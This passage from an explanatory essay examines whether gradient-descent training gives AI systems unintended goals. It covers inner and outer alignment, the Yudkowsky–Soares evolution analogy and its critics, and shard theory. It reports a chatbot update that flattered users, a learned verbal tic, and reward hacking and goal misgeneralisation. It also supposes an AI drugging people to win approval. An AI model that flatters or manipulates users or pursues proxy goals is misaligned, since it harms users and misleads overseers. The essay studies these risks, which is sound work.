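# Would Training by Gradient Descent Give AI Systems Goals That Humans Disapprove Of? The Arguments and the Comparison with Human Values

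## How training shapes what an AI system pursues

Gradient descent is the procedure used to train almost every current AI system, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. It starts with a network of near-random numbers and repeatedly makes small changes to them so that the network does better on a large set of examples. Developers choose the examples and how to score the network on them, but they do not write the system's goals directly, and nobody has a reliable way to work out those goals from the numbers afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether this process tends to produce goals that people would disapprove of. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about how training works and what the word "goal" means.

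### Gradient descent

A neural network takes in numbers that represent data such as text or an image and transforms them through layers of simple units called neurons to produce other numbers. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight. Weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers that training can change. Large models have billions of parameters.

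In a network that recognises images, early layers might respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). These patterns appear because they improve the score, without any programmer specifying them.

The score usually measures error, so lower is better, and researchers call it the loss. Suppose a sentence in the training text continues with "bread", and the model gave "bread" a probability of 0.25. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would have been about 0.69, and at 1 it would have been zero. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry says how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent then applies one rule to all the parameters at once:

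new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Because of the minus sign, each update moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The step is small because the gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters, so a large step could overshoot. Training repeats this with new batches of examples a very large number of times.

### Pretraining and post-training

Language models are trained in phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict human-written text from billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document but is not yet an assistant.

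Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, outlines how the company does this. Developers first train the base model further on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. During reinforcement learning, the model then writes several responses to a prompt, the responses are scored using reward signals, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Developers do write down what they want, but in post-training their written intentions affect the model only through examples and ratings, and developers must use judgement to weight the signals.

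### One update, worked through

Suppose a model must give one of two answers to a user's question. It gives the first with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is a single parameter and σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is always between 0 and 1. At θ = 0, p is 0.5. The first answer earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The model happens to give the first.

REINFORCE, an early and simple method for learning from rewards, changes the parameter θ by the step size times the reward times the slope of log p. (This is the rule from above with −reward × log p as the loss; the two minus signs cancel.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the slope term as the part that attributes the reward to the parameters that produced the action. Here the slope is 1 − p, or 0.5. With a step size of 1, θ rises by 0.5 and p rises to about 0.62. A second rewarded answer takes p to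 about 0.71 and a third to about 0.76, with the steps shrinking as the answer becomes more likely. When the model gives the other answer, the reward is 0 and θ doesn't change. Practical versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward so that a worse-than-average answer becomes less likely.

This arithmetic doesn't show why the model gave the first answer. A computation inside the model may track what would help the user, or it may track what the user would like to hear. On this question both lead to the same answer, so the reward is 1 in either case.

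Suppose the parameter is the sum of two parts, θ = a + b, where a is the strength of the care for the user and b is the strength of the habit of flattery. Both start at 0 and both favour the first answer. The gradient has the same entry for each, so each rises by 0.5, and p goes to about 0.73. After a thousand questions like this one, a and b will still have risen by equal amounts. If b had started larger than a, it would still be larger by the same amount. When the truth is unwelcome, care and flattery favour different answers, and the odds depend on a − b, which training has not yet changed. Training can separate the two only through questions on which they favour different answers and the reward consistently favours care or consistently favours flattery.

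The reward carries no information about the model's reasons, but those reasons still affect the update, because training strengthens the computations that were active when the model produced the answer. If flattery played no part in the answer, the entry for b is zero and flattery is not strengthened. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding good answers therefore does not guarantee good habits. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports an experiment in which training on correctly labelled answers still strengthened a bad habit.

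In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT produced behaviour close to the flattery case. OpenAI had made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's tentative explanation was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding this tendency in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The model did well on standard tests and trial users liked it, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, then began withdrawing it within days. This is a fairly clear case of a reward strengthening behaviour it was not meant to, although OpenAI could not determine exactly how much each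 change contributed.

### What counts as a goal

For this debate, a goal is an outcome or way of acting that a system's behaviour reliably steers toward, even when circumstances change. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without pursuing that result. People selected the shape because it holds water, but if the bottle cracks, the cap does nothing about it. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* uses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to explain what it means for a machine to aim at something. Deep Blue calculates where its moves might lead and favours those that fit a plan ending in checkmate. If the opponent replies differently, Deep Blue changes its moves but still aims for checkmate. It can do this without wanting checkmate in the way that a person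 wants food.

Hubinger and colleagues set a stricter standard for calling a system an optimizer: it must search internally through possible outputs or plans and pick those that do well by an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets this standard, because the standard concerns its inner workings. Many of the arguments about AI goals do not require a system to meet it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain interpretationism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well.

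MacDermott and colleagues propose testing whether a system has a goal by measuring how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising for something. In their example, a mouse that wanders a maze at random shows no sign of pursuing the cheese, and one that always takes the best turn shows the strongest sign. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise two objections in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If the maze contains no cheese, random wandering is as good as any other strategy, so the measure cannot tell a cheese-seeking mouse from an aimless one. It is also unclear whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each depends on how the observer has chosen to model the system.

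The sceptics' point about how finely goals are described is strong. The two-answer example illustrates it, since "help the user" and "please the user" fit the same behaviour until a case arises where they would lead to different actions. But the sceptical conclusion seems to go too far for practical purposes. Two candidate goals that fit all the behaviour seen so far would usually lead to different behaviour in some new situation, and an experimenter can create that situation.

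In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to walk to a goal square in text-drawn mazes of 7 to 15 squares a side. The model did about equally well when they mirrored a maze, rotated it or swapped start and finish, as one would expect if it was steering toward the square rather than following a habit of moving in some direction. They also trained probes, small programs that try to decode information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves mostly agreed with that map.

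A later version of the experiment added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, though nobody had asked it to, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. This tendency may come from games and stories, where keys nearly always open something, but that is a guess. The model had a goal that came from an instruction and a weaker tendency that did not.

It is fair to say that an AI system has a goal when assuming that goal works better than a simpler description, such as a fixed habit, for predicting what the system will do in situations unlike those that suggested the goal. Having a goal is a matter of degree. A thermostat has one in a very weak sense, and a language model may have a firm goal in one kind of task and no real goal in another.

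### Unintended goals, goals people disapprove of, and harmful goals

Training may give an AI system a goal other than the one its developers wanted, a goal that people might disapprove of if they knew about it, or a goal that does harm when the system pursues it. Writers on AI risk often conflate these possibilities, but an argument for one is not enough to establish the others.

OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT's sycophancy, its own Model Spec discouraged it, and the company saw risks to users' mental health. A stranger habit was bad in only some of these ways. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where one reward signal tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's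 responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only with the personality, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without it.

Nobody intended the goblin verbal tic, and it did little or no harm. Some people were charmed, others complained, and OpenAI removed the reward signal. A verbal tic barely counts as a goal, but this one did appear reliably outside the circumstances that had produced it. An unintended tendency can therefore be trivial, and it could in principle be welcome. For example, a model trained only to fix code might start warning users about security holes, and few would object. Sometimes a system instead pursues exactly the goal that someone gave it, and the result is a disaster.

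### Where the question came from

Disasters of that kind worried the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted the weights in its strategy according to which past games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer.

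In Wiener's examples of what might go wrong, machines are given purposes that differ from what people want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine learns strategy from war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants, and wins on points at the cost of national survival. If people cannot step in once such a machine is running, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

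That warning rests on the assumption that a machine ends up with the purpose its developers put into it. Hubinger and colleagues questioned this in 2019 by distinguishing the training objective, which is the criterion gradient descent uses to select among networks, from the learned objective, which is whatever the trained network pursues, if it pursues anything. They called the problem of matching the training objective to the developers' wishes outer alignment, and this is the problem Wiener described. Inner alignment is the further problem of matching the learned objective to the training objective, and it can arise even when the developers have chosen the training objective perfectly.

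One illustration is a maze in which every door is red. An agent rewarded for reaching doors could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour in training. Redness is a proxy because it accompanied the intended goal in training but may not do so later. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. Researchers have since produced failures of this kind in trained agents and named them goal misgeneralisation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* extends the point to highly capable systems. An AI that values reward itself, one with a patchwork of context-dependent habits, and one with a nearly arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

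Hubinger and colleagues used humans as an example of a learned objective that differed from the objective used for selection. Evolution selects organisms, roughly, for inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, counting its effect on relatives. Humans mostly do not care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offered this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warned that it would not hold up under intense scrutiny.

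Humans get their values from evolution, lifetime learning and culture. Over very many generations, evolution shapes genes that build a brain with innate drives, rewards and aversions, such as pain and the pleasure of sweetness. From birth on, that brain learns through reward, prediction and imitation, turning a few crude drives into tastes, attachments and habits that genes don't specify. Culture supplies much of what people learn, through language, stories, rules and the approval of others, and passes it on without genetic change. Gradient descent resembles evolution in that both are blind processes that build something by selecting on results. It resembles lifetime learning in that it adjusts the connections of a single network through experience, and pretraining on human text is a little like growing up in a culture. What writers expect AI systems to want depends largely on which of these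 similarities they treat as the main one.

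## The argument that AI systems will want something other than what they were trained for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have made the best-known case that training will give advanced AI systems goals their developers did not want. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, by which they mean AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and they also published a long online supplement that answers readers' objections. The claim in the book's title also depends on how much power such a system would have and what it would do to people, but the claim about goals comes first, since without it there would be little reason to expect a conflict.

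Yudkowsky and Soares see three places where a developer's wishes can get lost. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote the passage in order to attack it. What the training process actually rewards may differ from what the developers had in mind. The motivations that develop inside the AI may differ from what the training rewarded. And the AI may satisfy those motivations in a new way once it has more power. Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

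1. Training keeps whichever internal mechanism is easiest to find and improves performance straight away.
2. Such mechanisms are mostly proxies for the intended goal.
3. Many proxies fit the same training record, and so does the intended goal, so good behaviour in training cannot reveal which of them a system has.
4. More intelligence and more options pull the proxy and the intended goal apart.
5. A system far more capable than today's will therefore pursue ends that look strange and pointless to people, without bearing them any malice.

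### Squirrels and the easiest mechanism

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with squirrels. Food is scarce in winter, and many ancestors of modern squirrels starved before they could mate in the spring. Those with a slight inborn tendency to hide nuts survived a little more often and passed the tendency on, and over many generations it became a compulsion. A squirrel hoards because it has an urge to, not because it understands genes, and it plausibly does not even know that hidden nuts will be food later.

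A hypothetical squirrel that wanted only to spread its genes, and stored nuts as a calculated step toward that end, might well do the job better than real squirrels. The few studies on the subject suggest that real squirrels lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where they put them, and a planner would choose more memorable places. But a planner needs the concepts of winter, eating and mating and some grasp of how they connect, and squirrels' ancestors had to get through winters long before any of their brains could hold those ideas. An instinct needed much less machinery, so random variation produced it first.

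Beavers show how crude a successful mechanism can be. In experiments, they plugged holes in response to the sound of running water and ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. Real leaks nearly always make noise, so a beaver that works to stop the noise also maintains its dam.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent works in much the same way, since it too keeps whatever immediately improves results. They suspect that chatbots came to flatter people because an urge to flatter was easier to build than a considered wish to help. They think it fairly likely that a superintelligence would pass through a stage with shallow, squirrel-like drives and inherit a mess of goals from it. They call this one possible example, but they expect complications of some kind from any method that grows a mind without designing it.

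### Taste, and many goals behind one record

The human taste for sugar is the standard example of a proxy. An early human would have done best by wanting nutritious food, but that requires a brain that knows something about nutrition and genes that can attach a reward to that knowledge. Natural selection could far more easily connect a few sensations on the tongue to a reward system that already existed. Sweet foods tended to be high in calories, and people who got enough calories were more likely to survive and have children, so a liking for sweet things was a stand-in for nutrition, which was itself a stand-in for reproduction.

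When the available foods were fruit, roots and meat, nobody could have distinguished a preference for sweetness from a preference for nourishment. Suppose ripe fruit is both the sweetest and the most nourishing food within reach. A creature that always picks the sweetest food and one that always picks the most nourishing food will both eat fruit.

On another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a robot trained to paint a barn red. The robot might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from the owner. They think it would most likely have a jumble of such preferences that together lead it to paint the barn red. Similarly, many combinations of motives would make a chatbot friendly in the situations where developers trained it to be friendly.

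In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares describes an observer of early humans who has two theories. One is that humans care about reproducing and pursue everything else for its sake, and the other is that they care about food, sex and company, and will invent birth control as soon as they can. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will have more surviving children in the ancestral environment, so seeing this happen does not help the observer choose between them. Only odd cases would help, such as people gorging on honeycomb, which might hint at a sweet tooth unrelated to health. Soares considers the stranger behaviour of chatbots to be this kind of evidence.

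Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object that one could apply the same reasoning to anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone. Both motives would explain the cookies, but nobody takes the second seriously without specific evidence of malice. Part of the answer is that people already know that their colleagues have brains and upbringings like their own, and that poisoners are rare. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone has comparable background knowledge about AI systems.

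Still, the objection shows a limit of the argument, because observing a behaviour doesn't change the odds between two explanations that predict it equally well. Many goals fit the training record, so good behaviour alone may not justify inferring good goals, but this gives no reason to think the goals are bad. To argue that they are bad, Yudkowsky and Soares need the claim that training tends to find proxies first.

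### Sucralose and contraception

Better technology let people make food that tastes good without nourishing them. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, tastes intensely sweet but supplies no energy. Picking the sweetest thing is therefore no longer a good way to feed the body, although people's taste for sweetness has hardly changed. Many people know why a soft drink is bad for them and want it anyway, though Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that knowing about nutrition sometimes changes what people eat.

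In an earlier essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares gave a general reason to expect such splits. The best option by any standard is often an extreme one, and two standards that agree on ordinary options tend to disagree about extreme ones. A larger set of options contains more extremes, and a more intelligent agent is better at finding them and can create new ones.

Contraception is the example closest to the supposed goal of evolution. The desire for sex used to lead to children, and people can now satisfy it without having any. Egg and sperm banks let people have genetic children without sex or the work of raising them. A man who cared above all about spreading his genes would compete fiercely to become a donor, but the banks have to pay their donors. This evidence is a bit weaker than it sounds, because sperm banks reject most applicants and make tiresome demands on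 the rest. Still, if people wanted as many descendants as possible, it would be hard to explain why there is so little interest in donating.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay a shady superbeing one dollar to have a million children born next year, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 people, about 49% refused. When the price rose to $10,000, 30% said they would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares valued the offer at 21,739 children by dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes a person has, but a child inherits only 23 from each parent, so the figure should be closer to 43,500. They advise against taking the poll too seriously because Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are an unusual group, some may have distrusted the superbeing, and some who said yes may have had altruistic reasons.

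Many people do want children, an objection the supplement addresses in *A lot of people want kids*. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by imagining a future treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery, making the child immune to disease and leaving the personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would come to accept it. They take this to show that parents care about their children, their families and perhaps some of their traits, but hardly at all about genes. If an AI cared about kindness in the way that people care about genes, it would eventually invent something that did to kindness what contraception does to reproduction.

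No one knows what AI systems would want instead. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the example of an AI trained on human approval that discovers it can get the most approval by drugging people until they express happiness. A stranger possibility is that the AI has a preference people would never have thought of, and satisfies it with something as unlike human flourishing as sucralose is unlike sugar. Neither outcome requires hostility toward people, just as those who clear orangutans' forest for farmland mostly have nothing against orangutans. Whether such goals would be catastrophic depends on assumptions about power and about how much an AI might care for people alongside its other interests.

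A developer could try to catch the divergence in advance by giving the system more options in tests. The book's defenders doubt that such a test is possible where it matters most. A ruler who gives a possibly disloyal general one battalion at a time learns little about what the general would do with the whole army. A psychologist could not learn how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because the subject would not believe the set-up. This is a fair worry about the most extreme situations, but it applies less to the many intermediate ones, in which a system gains somewhat more freedom and developers can see how it uses that freedom.

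### Kindness as an accident

Evolution, like gradient descent, was blind, yet it produced creatures that are often kind. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Human Values Are Contingent* that this kindness resulted from a series of accidents that AI training will not repeat.

Their account starts with someone who winces on seeing another person drop a rock on a toe. Ancestral primates lived among allies and rivals, and those who could predict the others did better. Brains are hard to predict, but every primate could use its own brain as a rough model of its neighbours' brains. They conjecture that primates therefore evolved a way of imagining being someone else, which ran their ordinary mental machinery on the other's situation. The imagining was never completely separate from the imaginer's own feelings, so some of the pain came through. Friendship began with a need for allies, and romantic love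 with the species' mating patterns. Because primates at that stage couldn't reason explicitly about such problems, evolution produced shortcuts, and the separate attachments blurred into a general goodwill.

Gradient descent has no such shortcut, because a new network has no humanlike brain to use as a template. It has to learn from the outside that stubbed toes hurt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to robot arms. Someone who knew only biological arms might expect any working arm to need blood, but a metal arm does the same work without it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also in the supplement, argues that even if an AI grew up in an environment exactly like the human one, gradient descent would probably find other solutions to the problems that friendship and honesty solved for people, because it can reach a far wider range of solutions.

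Even evolution might not produce kindness if it happened again. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might calculate that one individual shares 50% of their ancestry and another 12.5%, and help each accordingly, without feeling the kind of kinship that can extend to a stranger.

Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, played a real part in ending most slavery. They suggest that it spread partly because it obliged Christians to send out missionaries. They would like to think that people would have come to care about everyone without Christianity, but they see little sign of this in history. However, the Mohists in ancient China and the Stoics in Greece and Rome taught concern for all people without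 any Christian influence, which makes universal concern look less like the luck of one religion. Their example is no evidence about minds of a different kind, though, because they had the same kind of brain as other humans.

In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* Yudkowsky and Soares argue that raising an AI like a child would fail because upbringing works only on a brain that is ready for it. They write that brains are not blank slates, and that a little kindness and a few lectures on the golden rule will not put human morality into an AI. Another species would have reacted differently to each event in human history, and each difference would have changed what happened next.

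They present much of this as a guess, and say that the real history of empathy is probably more complicated and may go back long before primates. They would be sad but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. They still think kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained on artificial tasks and the prediction of human text. The argument is weak because even a correct account of how humans became kind describes only one route to kindness. Language models learn from an enormous body of writing by people who are already kind some of the time, and the story about primates doesn't settle whether that provides another route.

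### Was fitness ever the target?

The examples of sugar and contraception assume that evolution had a target which humans then missed. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety, disputes this in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Suppose a breeder likes pale moths, and that a single gene with a light version and a dark version mostly determines their colour. There are 100 moths at the start. In 36 of them both copies of the gene are light, 48 have one copy of each, and in 16 both are dark. The breeder picks the moths that look pale enough, which turn out to be all 36 of the light moths, 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the dark ones. If each of these contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the numbers come out as follows:

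light version: 120 copies become 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark version: 80 copies become 2,600, so its fitness is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder was selecting for paleness. The two fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured it, and it would be odd to call fitness the breeder's aim. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting. When soot from factories blackened parts of England, dark peppered moths spread because birds found them harder to see, and when the air cleared the pale ones came back. In Sotala's view, evolution selects for particular traits at particular times, and the traits keep changing. Selection does not reliably raise average fitness either. When a few bushes grow trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all put energy into wood and shade one another, and each produces less fruit than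 the bushes did.

On this view, humans have not strayed very far from what evolution selected for. Selection favoured desires for sex, for children and for protecting them, among many others, and people still have all of these. People limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing newborns or leaving them to die, so contraception was not a sudden break with the past. Anthropologists working among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia counted 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have long had smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Modern people with few children may be weighing the same desires under new conditions. Sotala therefore tentatively draws the opposite of the usual lesson for AI. Selection for caring about offspring produced creatures that robustly care about their offspring, so training an AI to care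 about human values might work at least as well, especially if developers keep the training criterion constant.

Many on the other side already believe something close to Sotala's description of evolution. Around the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, rejected the idea that animals try to maximise their fitness, and an essay in *Discover* calls the theory that the brain does so "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong". Yudkowsky argued in an early essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, that organisms carry out adaptations that suited their ancestors' conditions, such as a taste for chocolate. In his 2022 essay Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, but he doubts that this improves the outlook, since an AI might conclude that human wishes are also too incoherent to count as clear goals.

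The replies to Sotala's post are mostly about what follows from these shared facts. One commenter pointed out that an old drive can produce new behaviour. Nobody could eradicate a disease until recently, when people driven by ancient motives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, wiped out smallpox. If an AI's drives are similarly abstract, its actions could change sharply when its circumstances do. Sotala answered that people long ago would have understood the motive and cheered for the doctors, and that an AI whose drives extended to new situations like this would generally please us. Another commenter argued that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because pregnancy is dangerous and burdensome, which helps explain why birth rates change so much where contraception becomes available.

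In this exchange, Sotala accepted a weaker version of the argument, that a drive will keep doing what it does when circumstances change, even if it no longer serves the purpose that explains why it arose. But Sotala rejected a stronger version, that the human case gives strong reason to expect behaviour so far from the training goal that it is almost unrecognisable.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues against the example of the DNA-free child. Biologists use "gene" both for a stretch of DNA and for a unit of heredity, and selection acts on the unit of heredity. Making spare copies of its DNA therefore doesn't increase an organism's fitness, and an organism that passed on its traits through some other material would still pass on its genes in the relevant sense. That seems right, and it removes most of the force of the example. It doesn't weaken the sperm bank example, because donors would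 pass on their traits in the ordinary way. The essay adds that creatures less single-minded about reproduction built industrial civilisation, which brought a population explosion. A commenter replied that nobody can measure how more single-minded creatures would have done, but we can see that people have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could.

The human case therefore supports two comparisons, depending on what "what the developers want" corresponds to. If it corresponds to fitness, which selection never represented in any mind, then humans did not come to want it. If it corresponds to a concrete trait such as care for one's children, humans largely kept it. Developers would like to be in the second position, but they can reward only behaviour that looks caring.

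### How much rests on the analogy

The philosopher William MacAskill read the book's case as an argument from analogy that, just as evolution could not have foreseen sucralose, developers will not foresee what a superintelligence wants. He objected that developers, unlike evolution, can watch a system in many chosen situations and correct it during training. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly objects that no engineer ever paused evolution to check its progress.

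In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution and cases from existing AI systems to argue that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. They acknowledge that if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, their warning would apply only to fools. For their stronger conclusion, they add that some complications are hard to notice and hard to fix, and that others would appear only after an AI had reflected at length, revised its own thinking or built other AIs. Testing and correction address the early complications much more directly than the late ones.

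A critic can fairly reply that a book for general readers separates these steps less clearly, and that many readers will think the analogy is the whole argument. The extra claims also need their own support. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, MacAskill asks how anyone can be confident that all the work possible before superintelligence, including work with AI help, will be insufficient. He estimates the risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on what one counts. Kraus doubts that there will be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems too strong to be recalled. If capabilities grow gradually, some of the complications that are supposed to appear late might appear early enough to study safely.

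### What follows if the premises hold

If the premises are true, an AI's good record in training doesn't show that it has the intended goal, and a system with many more options than it had in training could start pursuing something else while keeping all its skills. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the mildest form of this claim, that selecting by some criterion can produce something whose goals are not to satisfy that criterion. This result is enough to make it look careless to test only for good behaviour in familiar situations.

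Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. For this to be true, almost all the goals that fit the training record and that training is likely to find must be bad from a human point of view. The human case cannot establish this, because it is a single case and people disagree about whether to count it as a failure.

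The argument depends mostly on the claim that training produces a proxy goal before it produces the intended one. Greater intelligence and more options can widen the gap between the two, but only if one already exists. Squirrels were bound to have such a gap because they had no concept of reproduction for a drive to attach to. Pretraining, however, exposes a language model to human ideas of honesty, help and harm many times before it receives any reward. Gradient descent might strengthen a motive built on those ideas as easily as an urge to please, or more easily. Such a motive might also be harder to strengthen, since a concept that a model uses to predict what people write may not influence what the model does.

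## The argument that reward teaches values much as childhood does

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner base their account of human values on the resemblance between AI training and the learning a brain does over a lifetime. They are more hopeful about this comparison than Yudkowsky and Soares are about the one with evolution, which Pope considers a bad analogy for advanced AI. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of online essays, describes how a brain that starts with a few crude rewards could come to care about other people.

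On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, Pope compared giving an AI human values to copying a painting. A photograph matches the original's colours more exactly than a second painter could, but it lacks the brushstrokes and smell of paint that the painter's copy would have. People cannot list everything that matters about their own values, so Pope would rather repeat the process that produced them and get the unlisted parts roughly right. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why developers shouldn't instead look for a way to pull an AI toward whatever people want, since people would still be around to supply the details. Pope doubted that any such method exists. The comparison works only if brains and AI systems learn in similar ways. Pope thinks they do, because both get most of their abilities from prediction, and a much smaller amount of reward directs those abilities.

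### How a lasting concern could form

According to shard theory, the cortex, the part of the brain that does most of its learning and planning, starts out nearly random. Genes put very little knowledge there directly, but they build older circuits that produce rewards, for example when sugar touches the tongue. A shard is a set of learned computations that influences decisions in particular situations because similar influences led to reward in the past.

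David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes how a simple shard might begin. A baby flails about and eventually gets a lollipop into its mouth. The sugar triggers an inborn reward, and the brain strengthens the computations that had started in the last half minute or so. Many of these produce useless twitching, which doesn't reliably lead to more sugar, so they are strengthened little. Reaching for a red disc does lead to more sugar, so the computation behind it grows stronger each time. If crying sometimes brings the disc closer, the baby can also learn to cry as a step toward getting it.

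Concern for a person could form in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, uses a friend's smile as the source of reward. Suppose a girl tells a classmate a joke and he smiles. The smile triggers the reward, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to sit with him and remembering what he finds funny. Those thoughts come more easily the next time she sees him.

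On other days the reward comes when she shares her lunch or cheers him up after a fall. Her words and movements differ each time, but she is always thinking about him and what would please him, so the reward strengthens those thoughts in all of these situations. She has also learned to predict him quite well, including how he feels when she isn't there. Eventually the thought of him affects her choices even when she expects no smile. For example, she keeps a secret for him, though he will never know she kept it. Pope and Turner would say that she now has a friendship shard, and that this is what it means to value a friend.

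The girl could also have learned to enjoy being liked, since the same smiles would have rewarded that. Udell expects learners to pick up many such stand-ins at once, as long as each helps to bring about some reward. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a jumble of motives, but they disagree with Udell about whether it is likely to include something like real concern for the boy, and whether that concern would keep its influence as the learner becomes cleverer.

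*Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (LawrenceC, 2022), a critical summary of the theory, describes shards as making bids to a shared planner rather than each making its own plans. A baby's juice shard brings juice to mind because doing so has tended to result in juice. Which shards are active depends on the situation, so a person need not behave as if pursuing one consistent goal. Udell gives the example of someone who carefully avoids bars for weeks, then goes on a binge once a drink is in view.

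### What reward does to a learner

Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target. Textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to get as much reward as possible, and many readers concluded that an AI trained this way would want reward. Turner thinks this confuses the effect of reward with the learner's aim. People who go out for pizza are mostly thinking things like "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby", so the taste of the pizza strengthens those thoughts. Someone who went out thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would become a little more of a reward-seeker.

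Suppose developers press a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Doing so would strengthen its habit of pressing buttons, and after enough presses it would no longer bin rubbish. If the robot already cares about binning rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button.

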